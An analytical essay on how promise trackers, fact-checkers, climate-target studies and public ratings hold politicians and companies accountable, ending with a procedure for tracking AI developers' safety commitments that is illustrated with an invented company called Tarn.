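Six months into Trump's second term, the White House announced in *President Trump Has Kept His Promises* (2025) that he had "unquestionably delivered" on a list of 20 core promises. In January 2026 he told an audience in Detroit that he had kept all his promises. A month later, Jacobson and Sherman (2026) put the share kept at about 19% and the share stalled at nearly a third. Politicians and companies that grade themselves can choose which promises to count as well as how to rate them.

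### The promise not to cut Social Security

As a candidate in 2016, Trump promised in a single sentence not to cut Social Security, Medicare or Medicaid. PolitiFact split this into three entries. It rated the promise on Social Security as kept, the one on Medicare as a compromise (*Make no cuts to Medicare*) and the one on Medicaid as broken (*Make no cuts to Medicaid*). Splitting the sentence was sensible, since a single verdict would have hidden these differences.

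The Social Security rating caused an outcry because Trump's budgets had repeatedly proposed cuts to two disability programmes run by the Social Security Administration, though Congress had not passed them. Jacobson (2020) explained in *Trump proposed cuts, but Congress didn't bite* that PolitiFact rates outcomes, and Social Security benefits hadn't been cut. Critics quoted in Fox News' *PolitiFact faces backlash for explaining why Trump 'kept' campaign promise* (2020) found this absurd. One journalist joked that he had kept his resolution to lose weight because a shark had bitten off his leg.

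The rating can reasonably be defended, since Trump promised not to cut the programme and a failed proposal isn't a cut. PolitiFact also rated Obama's promise to close the prison at Guantanamo Bay as broken, even though he tried repeatedly and Congress refused to pay for it. A fact-checker that disregards failed attempts to keep a promise should arguably disregard failed attempts to break one too.

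But people read these records partly to find out whether they can rely on a politician's word, and a "kept" rating credits Trump for something Congress did. PolitiFact also gave the rating too early. A promise not to do something isn't kept until the time for doing it has passed, and in July 2020 Trump still had six months left in his term.

The best entry would have stayed open until January 2021 and then read "kept", with a prominent note that Trump had tried to make cuts and Congress had stopped him. If an AI company tried to release a model without the tests it had promised and a regulator blocked the release, a rating of "kept" without a similar note would mislead anyone deciding whether to trust the company's next promise.

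Jacobson rewrote the explanation on 24 July, conceding that Trump's actions "very well should have earned him a Promise Broken". The earlier version, which Fox News had quoted, said that Congress's inaction "helped Trump escape getting a Promise Broken". A note at the end mentions the update but doesn't reproduce the old wording. A tracker should save every version of its reasoning, even when the verdict stays the same, because a company may be disputing the reasons.

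### Promises to try

PolitiFact's focus on outcomes works badly when the promise was to make an effort. Molloy, in *PolitiFact’s “Trump-O-Meter” is an embarrassing encapsulation of the problem with modern media*, cites Obama's promise to put the full weight of his administration behind a law against workplace discrimination. His administration supported two versions of the bill, and he signed an order covering federal contractors. PolitiFact rated the promise broken because the bill never became law.

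Trump, on the other hand, promised that "we're going to be saying Merry Christmas at every store". Shops kept using "Happy Holidays", but PolitiFact rated the promise kept because Trump himself avoided the phrase. Molloy, who wrote for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, sees these ratings as favouritism towards Trump. Molloy's few hand-picked examples show PolitiFact applying its rule inconsistently, but they can't establish favouritism across hundreds of ratings.

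The solution is to judge what the person promised. If Obama promised to support a bill, his support is the outcome to judge. Some AI promises are similar, such as the December promise to "aim to hold" a board committee meeting by the end of January. A tracker could check whether the company set a date and invited the members. If it did neither, it would be hard to argue that it aimed to hold the meeting.

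For most other promises, judging by outcomes is fairer to AI companies than to presidents. Greenberg found that Trump did best at keeping promises when he could act alone, through executive orders. An AI company can publish a safety report or delay a release without a legislature's approval, so having tried is usually a weak excuse for not keeping a promise.

### How selection changes the score

PolitiFact's record of Obama shows how much a tracker's results depend on which promises it includes. Qiu (2017), in *Barack Obama's top 25 campaign promises*, reviewed his biggest promises. Despite the title, the article lists 24, of which Obama kept eight, compromised on eight and broke eight. He kept 33% of these, compared with 48% of all his promises. PolitiFact rated both groups on the same scale, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that big promises are harder to keep.

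The same gap had appeared by January 2011, when Obama had broken 16% of his top 25 promises but only 7% of the full list, according to Holan.

The choice of promises affects comparisons between presidents. PolitiFact chose 102 of Trump's "most significant pledges" in 2016, whereas many of the Obama promises it tracked were very specific, such as more money to conserve habitat for the Osceola turkey. On the full lists, Obama's share of kept promises is 23 percentage points higher than Trump's. The difference falls to about 9 points when Trump's list is compared with 24 of Obama's biggest promises. This second comparison is probably fairer, though 24 promises is a small sample and Obama had two terms. Jacobson warns against comparing presidents directly.

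A simple formula shows what is going on. Suppose a company keeps a share *a* of its hard promises and a share *b* of its easy ones, and hard promises make up a share *s* of the tracker's list. The share it appears to keep is:

sa + (1 − s)b

If a company keeps 30% of its hard promises and 90% of its easy ones, it scores 78% on a list where 20% of the promises are hard. It scores only 42% on a list where 80% are hard, although it has behaved the same way.

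Two trackers can also choose different lists of promises for the same politician. The Washington Post counted 282 promises from Trump's 2016 campaign but followed only the 60 in a "contract" he had signed. Kandelwal reported, before PolitiFact had finished its tally, that Trump had kept about 35% of his promises and broken 43% by the Post's count, and had kept 24% and broken 49% by PolitiFact's.

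The choice of promises can't explain all the differences between PolitiFact's ratings and the Washington Post's. After Trump's first year, the Post had rated 15 of the 60 promises it tracked as broken, while PolitiFact had rated 7 of about 100 as broken, according to Poynter (2018). The Post may have been quicker to rate a promise broken.

### How political scientists count pledges

Political scientists largely avoid the selection problem by coding every testable pledge in a party's manifesto. The largest comparison is *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, which covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They count a statement as a pledge only if it commits the party to a specific action or outcome and researchers can clearly determine whether it happened. They also report how often separate coders agreed.

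Researchers found that parties in government kept a substantial share of their pledges, and that those governing alone generally kept more than those in coalitions. These findings are more favourable than most voters' views, in part because researchers often count partly kept pledges as successes. Counting the promises PolitiFact rates as compromises as kept would raise Trump's first-term figure from 25% to 47%, and Biden's from 33% to 66%. A tracker should therefore always show partly kept promises separately.

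The academic method has its own weaknesses. It leaves out anything too vague to test, so a party that made three firm pledges and a hundred vague ones would be scored only on the three. It also usually gives minor and major pledges the same weight. But the approach would suit AI companies well, because a safety framework, like a manifesto, is a single dated document. A tracker could list every testable sentence in it and report how many others were too vague to test.

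### Whether fact-checkers agree

Two studies of agreement between fact-checkers reached very different results. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those statements, their ratings had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52, well below the roughly 0.75 for Stanford's transparency index. They agreed fairly well on clear truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

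Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours. They found 749 claims that both sites had checked and, after allowing for minor differences between the rating scales, only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

The studies differ partly in what they count as disagreement. If one fact-checker rates a claim "false" and another rates it "mostly false", Lim counts that as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues could treat it as minor. The kinds of claims studied probably matter too. Lim looked at politicians' statements, which often mix truth with exaggeration, whereas Snopes checks many viral stories that are made up.

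Agreement by chance would also be higher if many of the claims were made-up stories. Two people who each labelled 95% of claims false at random would agree on about 90% of them.

AI developers' promises vary in how easy they are to judge. Two trackers would almost certainly agree on whether Mistral had published a safety framework by February 2025, but they might well disagree about the autonomy exception in OpenAI's framework. If a tracker reports one agreement rate for all entries, many easy entries can hide frequent disagreement on the important ones, so it should report a separate rate for disputed entries.

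Neither study covers promises, and two fact-checkers who agree can still both be wrong.

### Who checks the fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network, which Poynter runs, sets standards for fact-checkers worldwide. Organisations that sign its code commit to nonpartisanship and fairness, to openness about their sources, funding and methods, and to honest corrections. An outside assessor reviews each application, and the Network publishes both the application and the assessment. Signatories must renew their status periodically, and anyone can complain about a serious violation.

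Applicants to the International Fact-Checking Network disclose more than most AI trackers do. PolitiFact, for example, reported 14 full-time staff, three paid interns and three freelancers (International Fact-Checking Network, 2020). The network's code also seems to have influenced how fact-checkers explain themselves. Holan, in *PolitiFact's fact-checking methodology*, credits it with shaping a major revision of PolitiFact's published rules.

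An assessor applying the code can confirm that an organisation publishes its funders and corrects its errors without finding out whether its verdicts are right. Poynter runs the body that sets the code and also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known organisations that body certifies. Outside assessors and public files reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

AI trackers could set up a similar scheme fairly cheaply by agreeing on a short code, having an outsider review each tracker every year or two, and publishing the reviews. The reviewer should also recheck a sample of verdicts, which would fill the main gap in the Network's system. Poynter's position suggests that neither the trackers nor their owners should run the scheme.

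### When Meta stopped paying

Signing the code also brought in money. In December 2016 Facebook, now Meta, began paying fact-checkers to review posts, and it required them to be certified by the Network. Facebook flagged suspicious posts, fact-checkers such as PolitiFact judged their accuracy, and Facebook alone decided what to do about them.

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Fact-checkers rejected this and pointed out that they never had the power to remove posts. The American programme ended that April. Meta replaced it with notes written and rated by users, but initially kept its fact-checking partners in other countries.

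Meta's programme had become the largest source of income for fact-checkers worldwide, according to the Network's surveys. Meta's decision to withdraw in the United States therefore also threatened organisations in other countries, because it could end their contracts too. Even if Meta never interfered with a verdict, fact-checkers knew it could leave, and some may have been more careful about criticising it, though the withdrawal isn't evidence that anyone was.

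PolitiFact's rules require it to disclose any donation above $1,000 and any organisation that provided more than 5% of the previous year's revenue. It refuses money from political parties, candidates and anonymous donors, and its contracts guarantee its editorial independence. These rules let readers see which funders PolitiFact depends on and discourage interference, but they don't make up for the lost revenue if a large funder leaves.

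A promise tracker is especially vulnerable to a loss of funding because its work takes years. If it closes in 2027, nobody may be left to check a promise due in 2028. A tracker could limit each funder to, say, a quarter of its budget, and keep enough money in reserve to judge the promises due in the next year. It should also arrange for another organisation to take over its archive if it closes.

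### Whether being checked changes what politicians do

The best evidence that fact-checking can change politicians' behaviour comes from two experiments. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local partner. During the 2012 campaign, they sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators letters warning that fact-checkers were active in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. Another third got a letter that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest got no letter.

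About 1% of the legislators who got the warning later received a negative PolitiFact rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with 2.7% of the others. The warned group's rate was more than 60% lower, but it represents only about four people, and six more cases in that group would have almost eliminated the difference. The experiment also tested only a reminder about fact-checking, so it can't show how legislators react to a bad rating.

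Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio tested that more directly in *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022). They worked with an Italian fact-checking organisation for 16 weeks and randomised which politicians had their incorrect statements publicly corrected. Politicians who were corrected later made fewer incorrect statements, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The study covered only a few dozen national politicians in one country.

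The Italian politicians made fewer false statements, but they didn't make more correct ones. They seem to have become vaguer, making fewer claims that anyone could check, so the public may not have learned any more.

Both experiments concern statements of fact, which a politician can easily correct or avoid. Keeping a promise to delay a model could cost an AI company a great deal, so a public verdict may do little to change its decision, even if the same kind of verdict makes a politician more careful. But a company can be vague just as easily as a politician can. A tracker should therefore record how many testable promises each company makes every year, as well as how many it keeps, so that readers can see if a company improves its record by promising less.

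## What happened when corporate climate targets fell due

Corporate climate targets leave less room for argument than most politicians' promises because they usually specify an amount and a year. Hundreds came due in 2020, so researchers could count how many companies met their targets and see what happened to those that didn't.

### Targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020. They used companies' own emissions reports, collected by CDP, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

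By their own account, 633 of the companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without giving the result. The researchers call these targets "disappeared". Finnair's target was one of them, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. They listed two new targets instead, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

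Some companies drop a target to replace it with a more ambitious one, so a dropped target isn't always a hidden failure. But where the researchers could compare a dropped target with the emissions the company later reported, 63% of companies would have missed it. If the same share holds for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 companies fell short in total, not 88. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, because only 15% of them disappeared in 2020.

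The success rate therefore depends heavily on how one counts the targets that disappeared. It is 88% if they are left out, 61% if they all count as failures, and about 72% on the rough estimate above. The number of disappeared targets is probably too low, because a company that met one target and quietly dropped another counts as a success, and the sample leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. A tracker of AI companies' commitments should keep an entry open after a company stops mentioning a promise, and judge the promise on whatever evidence the company still publishes.

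Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but 39% of the industry's targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, but they add that reports of success may be less reliable where there are no such rules. If the first explanation is right, closer scrutiny of AI companies could lead them to abandon promises before the deadline, unless someone also tracks abandoned promises.

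### The reward for announcing

Very few people heard about the missed targets.

| | Met | Missed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Issued a press release about the result | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Had press coverage of the result | 48 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 companies acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The three companies that got press coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, were all among the 26. Journalists seem to have relied on the companies' own admissions, so companies that admitted failure risked more embarrassment than those that didn't. A tracker that checks every deadline itself would remove this disadvantage.

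Missing a target had little visible effect. Share prices and trading volumes didn't react significantly. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed saw no significant worsening in the tone of their press coverage or in their environmental scores from two rating agencies, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was that MSCI, one of the agencies, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

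Companies benefited more from announcing a target. Share prices didn't respond to announcements either, but press coverage became more favourable and both agencies' environmental scores rose. The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results.

This adds something to the earlier model, which assumed that a company gains nothing by making a promise. Let A be the reward for announcing one. A company that never intends to keep its promise saves no more money than a company that promises nothing, so the empty promise pays when:

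A > pL

As before, p is the chance that a breach becomes public, L is the company's resulting loss, and A is its gain from announcing a promise. If breaches become public only through press coverage, p was 3/88, or about 3%, and L would have to be more than 29 times A to discourage empty promises. A tracker can raise p, and it can lower A by giving no credit for a promise until it falls due. SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks, like the environmental scores, give credit when the promise is announced.

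### What the study can't show

Companies were not randomly assigned to miss their targets, so the researchers compared how each group's scores and coverage changed after the results were out. This method accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for other events that affected one group more. The researchers also tested whether the pandemic, the ambition of the targets or earlier news about progress could explain the lack of consequences, and concluded that none did.

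Timing is a bigger problem, because investors got CDP's data on the final results in October 2021, and the yearly data on scores, press coverage and shareholder proposals end that same year. If a rating agency marked a company down in 2022, the study would have missed it. The study could also have missed a modest penalty, because the group that failed had only 88 companies.

Hardly anyone knew about these broken promises, so the study doesn't show that people are indifferent to them. In the days around the news stories about their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell nearly 6% and FedEx's about 4%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the following year. Two companies are limited evidence, and other news may have moved their shares, but L may be substantial once a failure becomes public.

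Most companies met their targets even though missing them would have done them little harm. Some may have chosen easy targets or saved money by using less energy. In the model's terms, g was probably below zero for these companies, so they needed no deterrent. Many AI developers' commitments, such as publishing a policy, are likely to be similar, but a public track record also has to deter developers from breaking commitments that are expensive to keep.

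Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. Jiang and colleagues think these companies may have learned that missing a target was harmless. But the most committed companies would probably have set targets first anyway.

### Companies that were rated badly

Research on an older set of environmental ratings is more encouraging. KLD rated companies' environmental records for investors interested in social responsibility. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. According to Chicago Booth, they found that poorly rated companies tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

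Some of that improvement might have happened without the ratings, since heavy polluters have more to cut and a very bad year is often followed by a better one. The poor ratings were still informative, as Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concerns" summarised companies' past environmental performance fairly well, while its "strengths" didn't accurately predict pollution.

Good ratings may even do harm. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies performed worse after receiving a favourable rating. An AI company at the top of an index could similarly relax its efforts.

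Comparison with rivals also seems to help. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated manufacturers reduced their emissions more when their peers were also rated, Chicago Booth reports. Rated peers could even affect unrated companies.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

For years, the best-known success story about public grades was Los Angeles County's hygiene grade cards for restaurants, introduced in January 1998. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

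Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The three researchers had accepted the result themselves until they tried to plan a similar experiment in Seattle.

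The original study used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records going back to 1983 and found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grades arrived. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended, including in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

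| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

They then applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy in those years. The model found an "effect" of roughly a quarter there, about the same as in Los Angeles. When they used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect of the grades disappeared.

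Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to California as a whole. They conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, but it would not easily explain why Orange County's salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998 while Los Angeles's fell by only 20%. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

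The critics have the stronger argument, so the grades are not proof that a public record prevents harm. They didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, which may well be right. Grades can raise scores without preventing illness, just as an AI company can publish more safety reports without making its models safer.

The dispute is also a warning against crediting a tracker with a change too quickly. If AI companies disclose more in 2026 than in 2025, a tracker could be the reason, but so could SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A fairer test would compare promises the tracker lists with similar promises it leaves out.

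Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that when Yelp showed restaurants' hygiene scores to customers choosing where to eat, their intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. These figures measure intentions to buy, not actual purchases.

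### Campaigners and the Ranking Digital Rights index

Few people consult an AI tracker when choosing a product, so someone will often need to bring its findings to people who can act on them. Kogen, whom Ranking Digital Rights hired to evaluate its index, interviewed 14 civil society groups about this. Ranking Digital Rights published Kogen's summary as *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022).

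Journalists often distrust campaigners because campaigners have a cause. An index with a rigorous, open method provides evidence that looks more objective, and it saves newspapers some of the cost of investigating. Groups with different concerns, such as children's rights or censorship, can also each pick out the indicators that support their case.

But many of the groups didn't know how to use the data. The index had 58 indicators covering 14 companies and 43 services, which produced tens of thousands of data points. Small, overworked organisations had no time to go through them, and many wanted Ranking Digital Rights to sort the data for them. Kogen replies that the analysis can be as simple as comparing companies on a single indicator, but a group that doesn't know which indicator to look at still needs help.

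Kogen's study shows that campaigners valued the index, but it didn't test whether the index led any company to change a policy. Groups willing to discuss an index in an interview may also like it more than other groups do.

### Making a record easy to act on

The climate targets had due dates, but there was no set day when everyone looked at the results. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing emissions results, like those for company earnings. Investors and journalists prepare for earnings days, and research cited in the paper links missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and bad press.

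An AI tracker can set such dates itself. The companies that signed the September accord have deadlines on 31 December and 31 January, so a tracker could announce now that it will publish results a week after each one. It could show all six companies in one table. If four have hired an auditor, the other two can't easily say the deadline was unrealistic.

A fixed date or a comparison will not help much if readers have no decision to make. Restaurant customers can eat elsewhere, and the investors who used KLD's ratings could buy other shares. Whoever runs an AI tracker has to find readers with a similar choice.

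### Who could act on an AI record

Large business customers and governments are the most promising users of the tracker. They sign contracts at known times and can ask a supplier to explain a broken promise before they sign. They can also write the promise into the contract, so that the supplier owes them something if it breaks the promise. A purchasing officer won't read hundreds of entries, so the tracker would need to show which promises affect the product on offer.

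Insurers also make decisions on a schedule, when they price or renew a policy. They would care about promises that affect claims, such as those on security and testing, and much less about whether a company held a board meeting on time. To adjust a premium, though, an insurer needs some idea of how often broken promises lead to losses, and AI companies have so far had few comparable promises in place long enough for anyone to work that out.

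Employees and job applicants can refuse to work for a company. Employees may also know whether an entry is right, and they can cite a published verdict in internal arguments. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That is plausible, but Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no example.

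Politicians and regulators have acted more visibly. In 2025 British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments against Google, and in 2026 California filed its lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission began its investigation. These cases show that officials take companies' safety statements seriously, but not that a tracker prompted any of these actions.

Investors seem less likely to hold AI developers to their commitments, since share prices did not react when companies missed their climate targets. But once a developer sells shares to the public, investors gain a legal means of putting pressure on it.

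### Anthropic's shares and securities law

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which exposes its safety statements to securities law. A company files a registration statement before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in the offering can sue if that document contained a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they can't recover anything if their shares are worth more than they paid.

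Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers more kinds of statement, which can include a safety framework or a blog post if it would matter to investors. The rule already applied when Anthropic sold shares privately, but investors can bring a class action much more easily over shares that trade on a public market. They have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result.

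Statements of fact, such as a company's claim that it tested a model before release, carry the most legal risk because they are either true or false. A promise to delay a dangerous model is harder to challenge, because a company that changes its mind didn't necessarily lie when it made the promise. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements of commitment to safety, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Federal law also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

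A company that quietly drops a promise may be fairly safe legally. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company said misleading. A company that tells investors it follows its safety framework after knowingly breaking it is in much more legal danger than one that says nothing.

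Investors also need to have lost money before they can sue. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 workers in 2010, the company's share price fell and shareholders sued, alleging that it had misled them about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million. Most of the missed climate targets would have given shareholders nothing to recover, because the share price didn't move. A broken AI promise will probably matter to securities lawyers only if it comes to light through an event that lowers the share price, such as an accident or a government action.

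If that happens, a tracker's dated copies could help show what the company had told investors when they bought shares. But the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to replace firm statements about safety with vague ones, so a tracker should compare Anthropic's promises before and after its listing.

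## Recording one promise, from entry to appeal

A tracker's dated copy of a promise is weak evidence, in court or elsewhere, if the company can plausibly claim that the tracker altered it. Readers also need to know that the tracker chose its standard for judging the promise before seeing what the company did. An invented example shows how a procedure can deal with both problems.

On 2 February 2026, a company called Tarn announces, "We will publish an outside test report within 30 days of every major release." It then releases three models.

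| Release | Report due | What Tarn published |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1 April | A full report on 26 March |
| 1 June | 1 July | A full report on 13 July |
| 1 September | 1 October | A report on 30 September, with 31 of its 40 pages blacked out |

Each release has its own deadline, so the tracker opens three entries and links them to the same text.

### Saving the text

On the day of the announcement, the tracker saves Tarn's web page and computes its hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint for a file. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, stored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers this way and found that developers had replaced nine files with changed text while keeping the same web address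 or version label. Two of those changes were material, meaning they altered what the company had committed to do.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not how old it is. To establish the date, the tracker sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. Anyone can later recompute the hash from the saved file and check the signature. If both are correct, the file existed by 2 February. They don't prove that Tarn wrote it, so the tracker should also ask an independent archive to save the page. Zhu got fourteen files from the Internet Archive but couldn't retrieve three other versions known to have existed.

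The tracker then adds the hash to a public append-only log, a list that it can extend but can't secretly rewrite. Each line includes a hash that depends on the line before:

hash of line n = H(record n, hash of line n − 1)

Here H is the hashing method. If the tracker later alters line 5, the hashes of line 5 and every line after it change, and anyone who kept a copy of a later hash will notice. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to catch falsely issued security certificates. The tracker could still rebuild the whole log and show the new version to people who had never seen the old one. To prevent this, it should send the latest hash to several outside groups every week. The log still can't reveal a promise that the tracker never entered.

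### Fixing the test in advance

Tarn could argue about almost every word of its promise, even though it sounds precise. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the White House commitments, which kept them close to what the companies had signed, but they still had to decide what evidence would show that a company "empowers" its safety teams. The tracker should make such decisions before the first deadline. It publishes this test on 16 February and invites Tarn to object.

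| Tarn's words | What the tracker will check |
|---|---|
| "major release" | Customers can use the model, and Tarn has given it a new name or version number. Previews count. |
| "outside" | Tarn neither employs the testers nor owns their organisation. It may pay them. |
| "test report" | The testers examined the model Tarn released, and the public text gives a result for each test. Tarn may withhold details that would help an attacker. |
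| "within 30 days" | The report is online by the end of the thirtieth day after the release date. |

The tracker also announces that a late report will count as a broken promise, and that the entry will show how late it was. Tarn chose the deadline, and a report is much less useful to customers if it appears after most of them have adopted the model. Another tracker might reasonably choose "partly kept", since the public does get the report. Whichever rule a tracker chooses, it has to apply it to every company.

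It also gives the promise high importance, because outside tests are one of the few checks on what Tarn reports about its own models.

### Evidence and two separate verdicts

Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks and press reports. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score. Published information would be enough to establish Tarn's dates. But companies rarely publish proof that they broke a promise, so a tracker should also accept court records, statements from the testers and documents whose origin it can confirm.

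A tracker that may call a promise broken should search as hard for evidence against the company as for evidence in its favour. As part of their search, Wang and colleagues had a language model look for things a company had done that "might fit under" each indicator. That search for favourable evidence suits a score in which a company gets zero unless there is evidence to justify a point.

For each of Tarn's releases, the tracker saves the report and asks the testers whether it matches what they delivered. Two reviewers then each write a verdict and their reasons without seeing the other's. They agree that Tarn kept its promise in March and broke it in June.

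They disagree about September. The visible pages name the testers and give a pass or fail for each test, but Tarn has blacked out the passage identifying the version they examined. The first reviewer chooses "partly kept", because a report by outside testers appeared on time. The second chooses "cannot be determined", because a report on an earlier version wouldn't fulfil the promise at all. A third reviewer reads both sets of reasons, without names, and agrees with the second. That seems right, since the verdict could be "kept" or "broken" depending on which version was tested. The entry shows both original verdicts so readers can see the case was close.

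### Reply, publication and appeal

The tracker sends Tarn the draft verdicts and all the evidence except anything that would identify a confidential source, and gives it 14 days to reply. Tarn answers that June's model was only a minor update. The verdict stands because Tarn gave the model a new version number and sold access to it, which meets the February test. Without that test, this could have led to a long argument. As for September, Tarn replies that the testers had the final version and that the blacked-out pages describe methods of attack. It provides no evidence, and the testers say a non-disclosure agreement prevents them from commenting.

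The tracker publishes the verdicts with Tarn's replies on the same page, and Tarn appeals. Three people who had no part in the first decision hear the appeal. To choose them, the tracker takes a published list, removes anyone with ties to Tarn, and draws three names at random, much as Gujarat's regulator assigns auditors. They see the whole file and have 30 days to decide, the usual limit for a disputed credit report.

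Tarn is right about one error in the June entry, which gave the delay as 13 days instead of 12 because the tracker had counted the release date as the first day. The panel corrects the number and upholds the verdict. For September, it offers to have one person acceptable to both sides read the missing passage in confidence, but Tarn declines.

| Release | First two verdicts | Final verdict | Reason |
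|---|---|---|---|
| March | Kept, kept | Kept | Full outside report on day 24 |
| June | Broken, broken | Broken, 12 days late | Full outside report on day 42 |
| September | Partly kept, cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Tarn won't show which version the testers examined |

The tracker records the counting mistake in a public log of corrections, with the date, the old and new wording, who found the error and whether it changed the verdict. The fact-checkers' code already requires honest corrections, and putting them in the append-only log makes it hard for a tracker to delete an embarrassing one later.

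### Summarising without a grade

Suppose the tracker has 24 entries for Tarn, including these three. It decided how important each one was when it opened the entry.

| Importance | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Cannot be determined | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Low | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tarn could truthfully advertise that it had kept 12 of the 16 promises with a known outcome, or 75%, but nine of those 12 were minor. Of the ten important promises that have come due, it has certainly kept three, and could have kept as many as seven, because four are undetermined. "Between three and seven of ten" is less convenient than a grade, but it shows how much people outside Tarn don't know. The tracker should also give the reason for each undetermined verdict.

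### Estimating how often the tracker is wrong

The earlier model depended on p, the chance that the tracker records a broken promise as broken, and q, the chance that it records a kept promise as broken. A tracker can estimate both if someone later finds out whether the promises were kept. Suppose it has 200 entries across several companies, and the companies let an outside auditor inspect their internal records for 30 of those entries. The auditor picks ten entries at random from each kind of verdict.

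| Tracker's verdict | Entries | Audited | Found to be broken | Estimated broken, all entries | Estimated kept, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 30 | 10 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Kept | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Cannot be determined | 70 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 49 |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 13 | 58 | 142 |

The last two columns apply the auditor's findings to all the entries with the same verdict. They give:

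p = 27/58 ≈ 0.47

q = 3/142 ≈ 0.02

Using only the 30 audited entries would give 9/13, or 0.69, for p, which is much too high because the audit covered a third of the "broken" verdicts but only a tenth of the "kept" ones.

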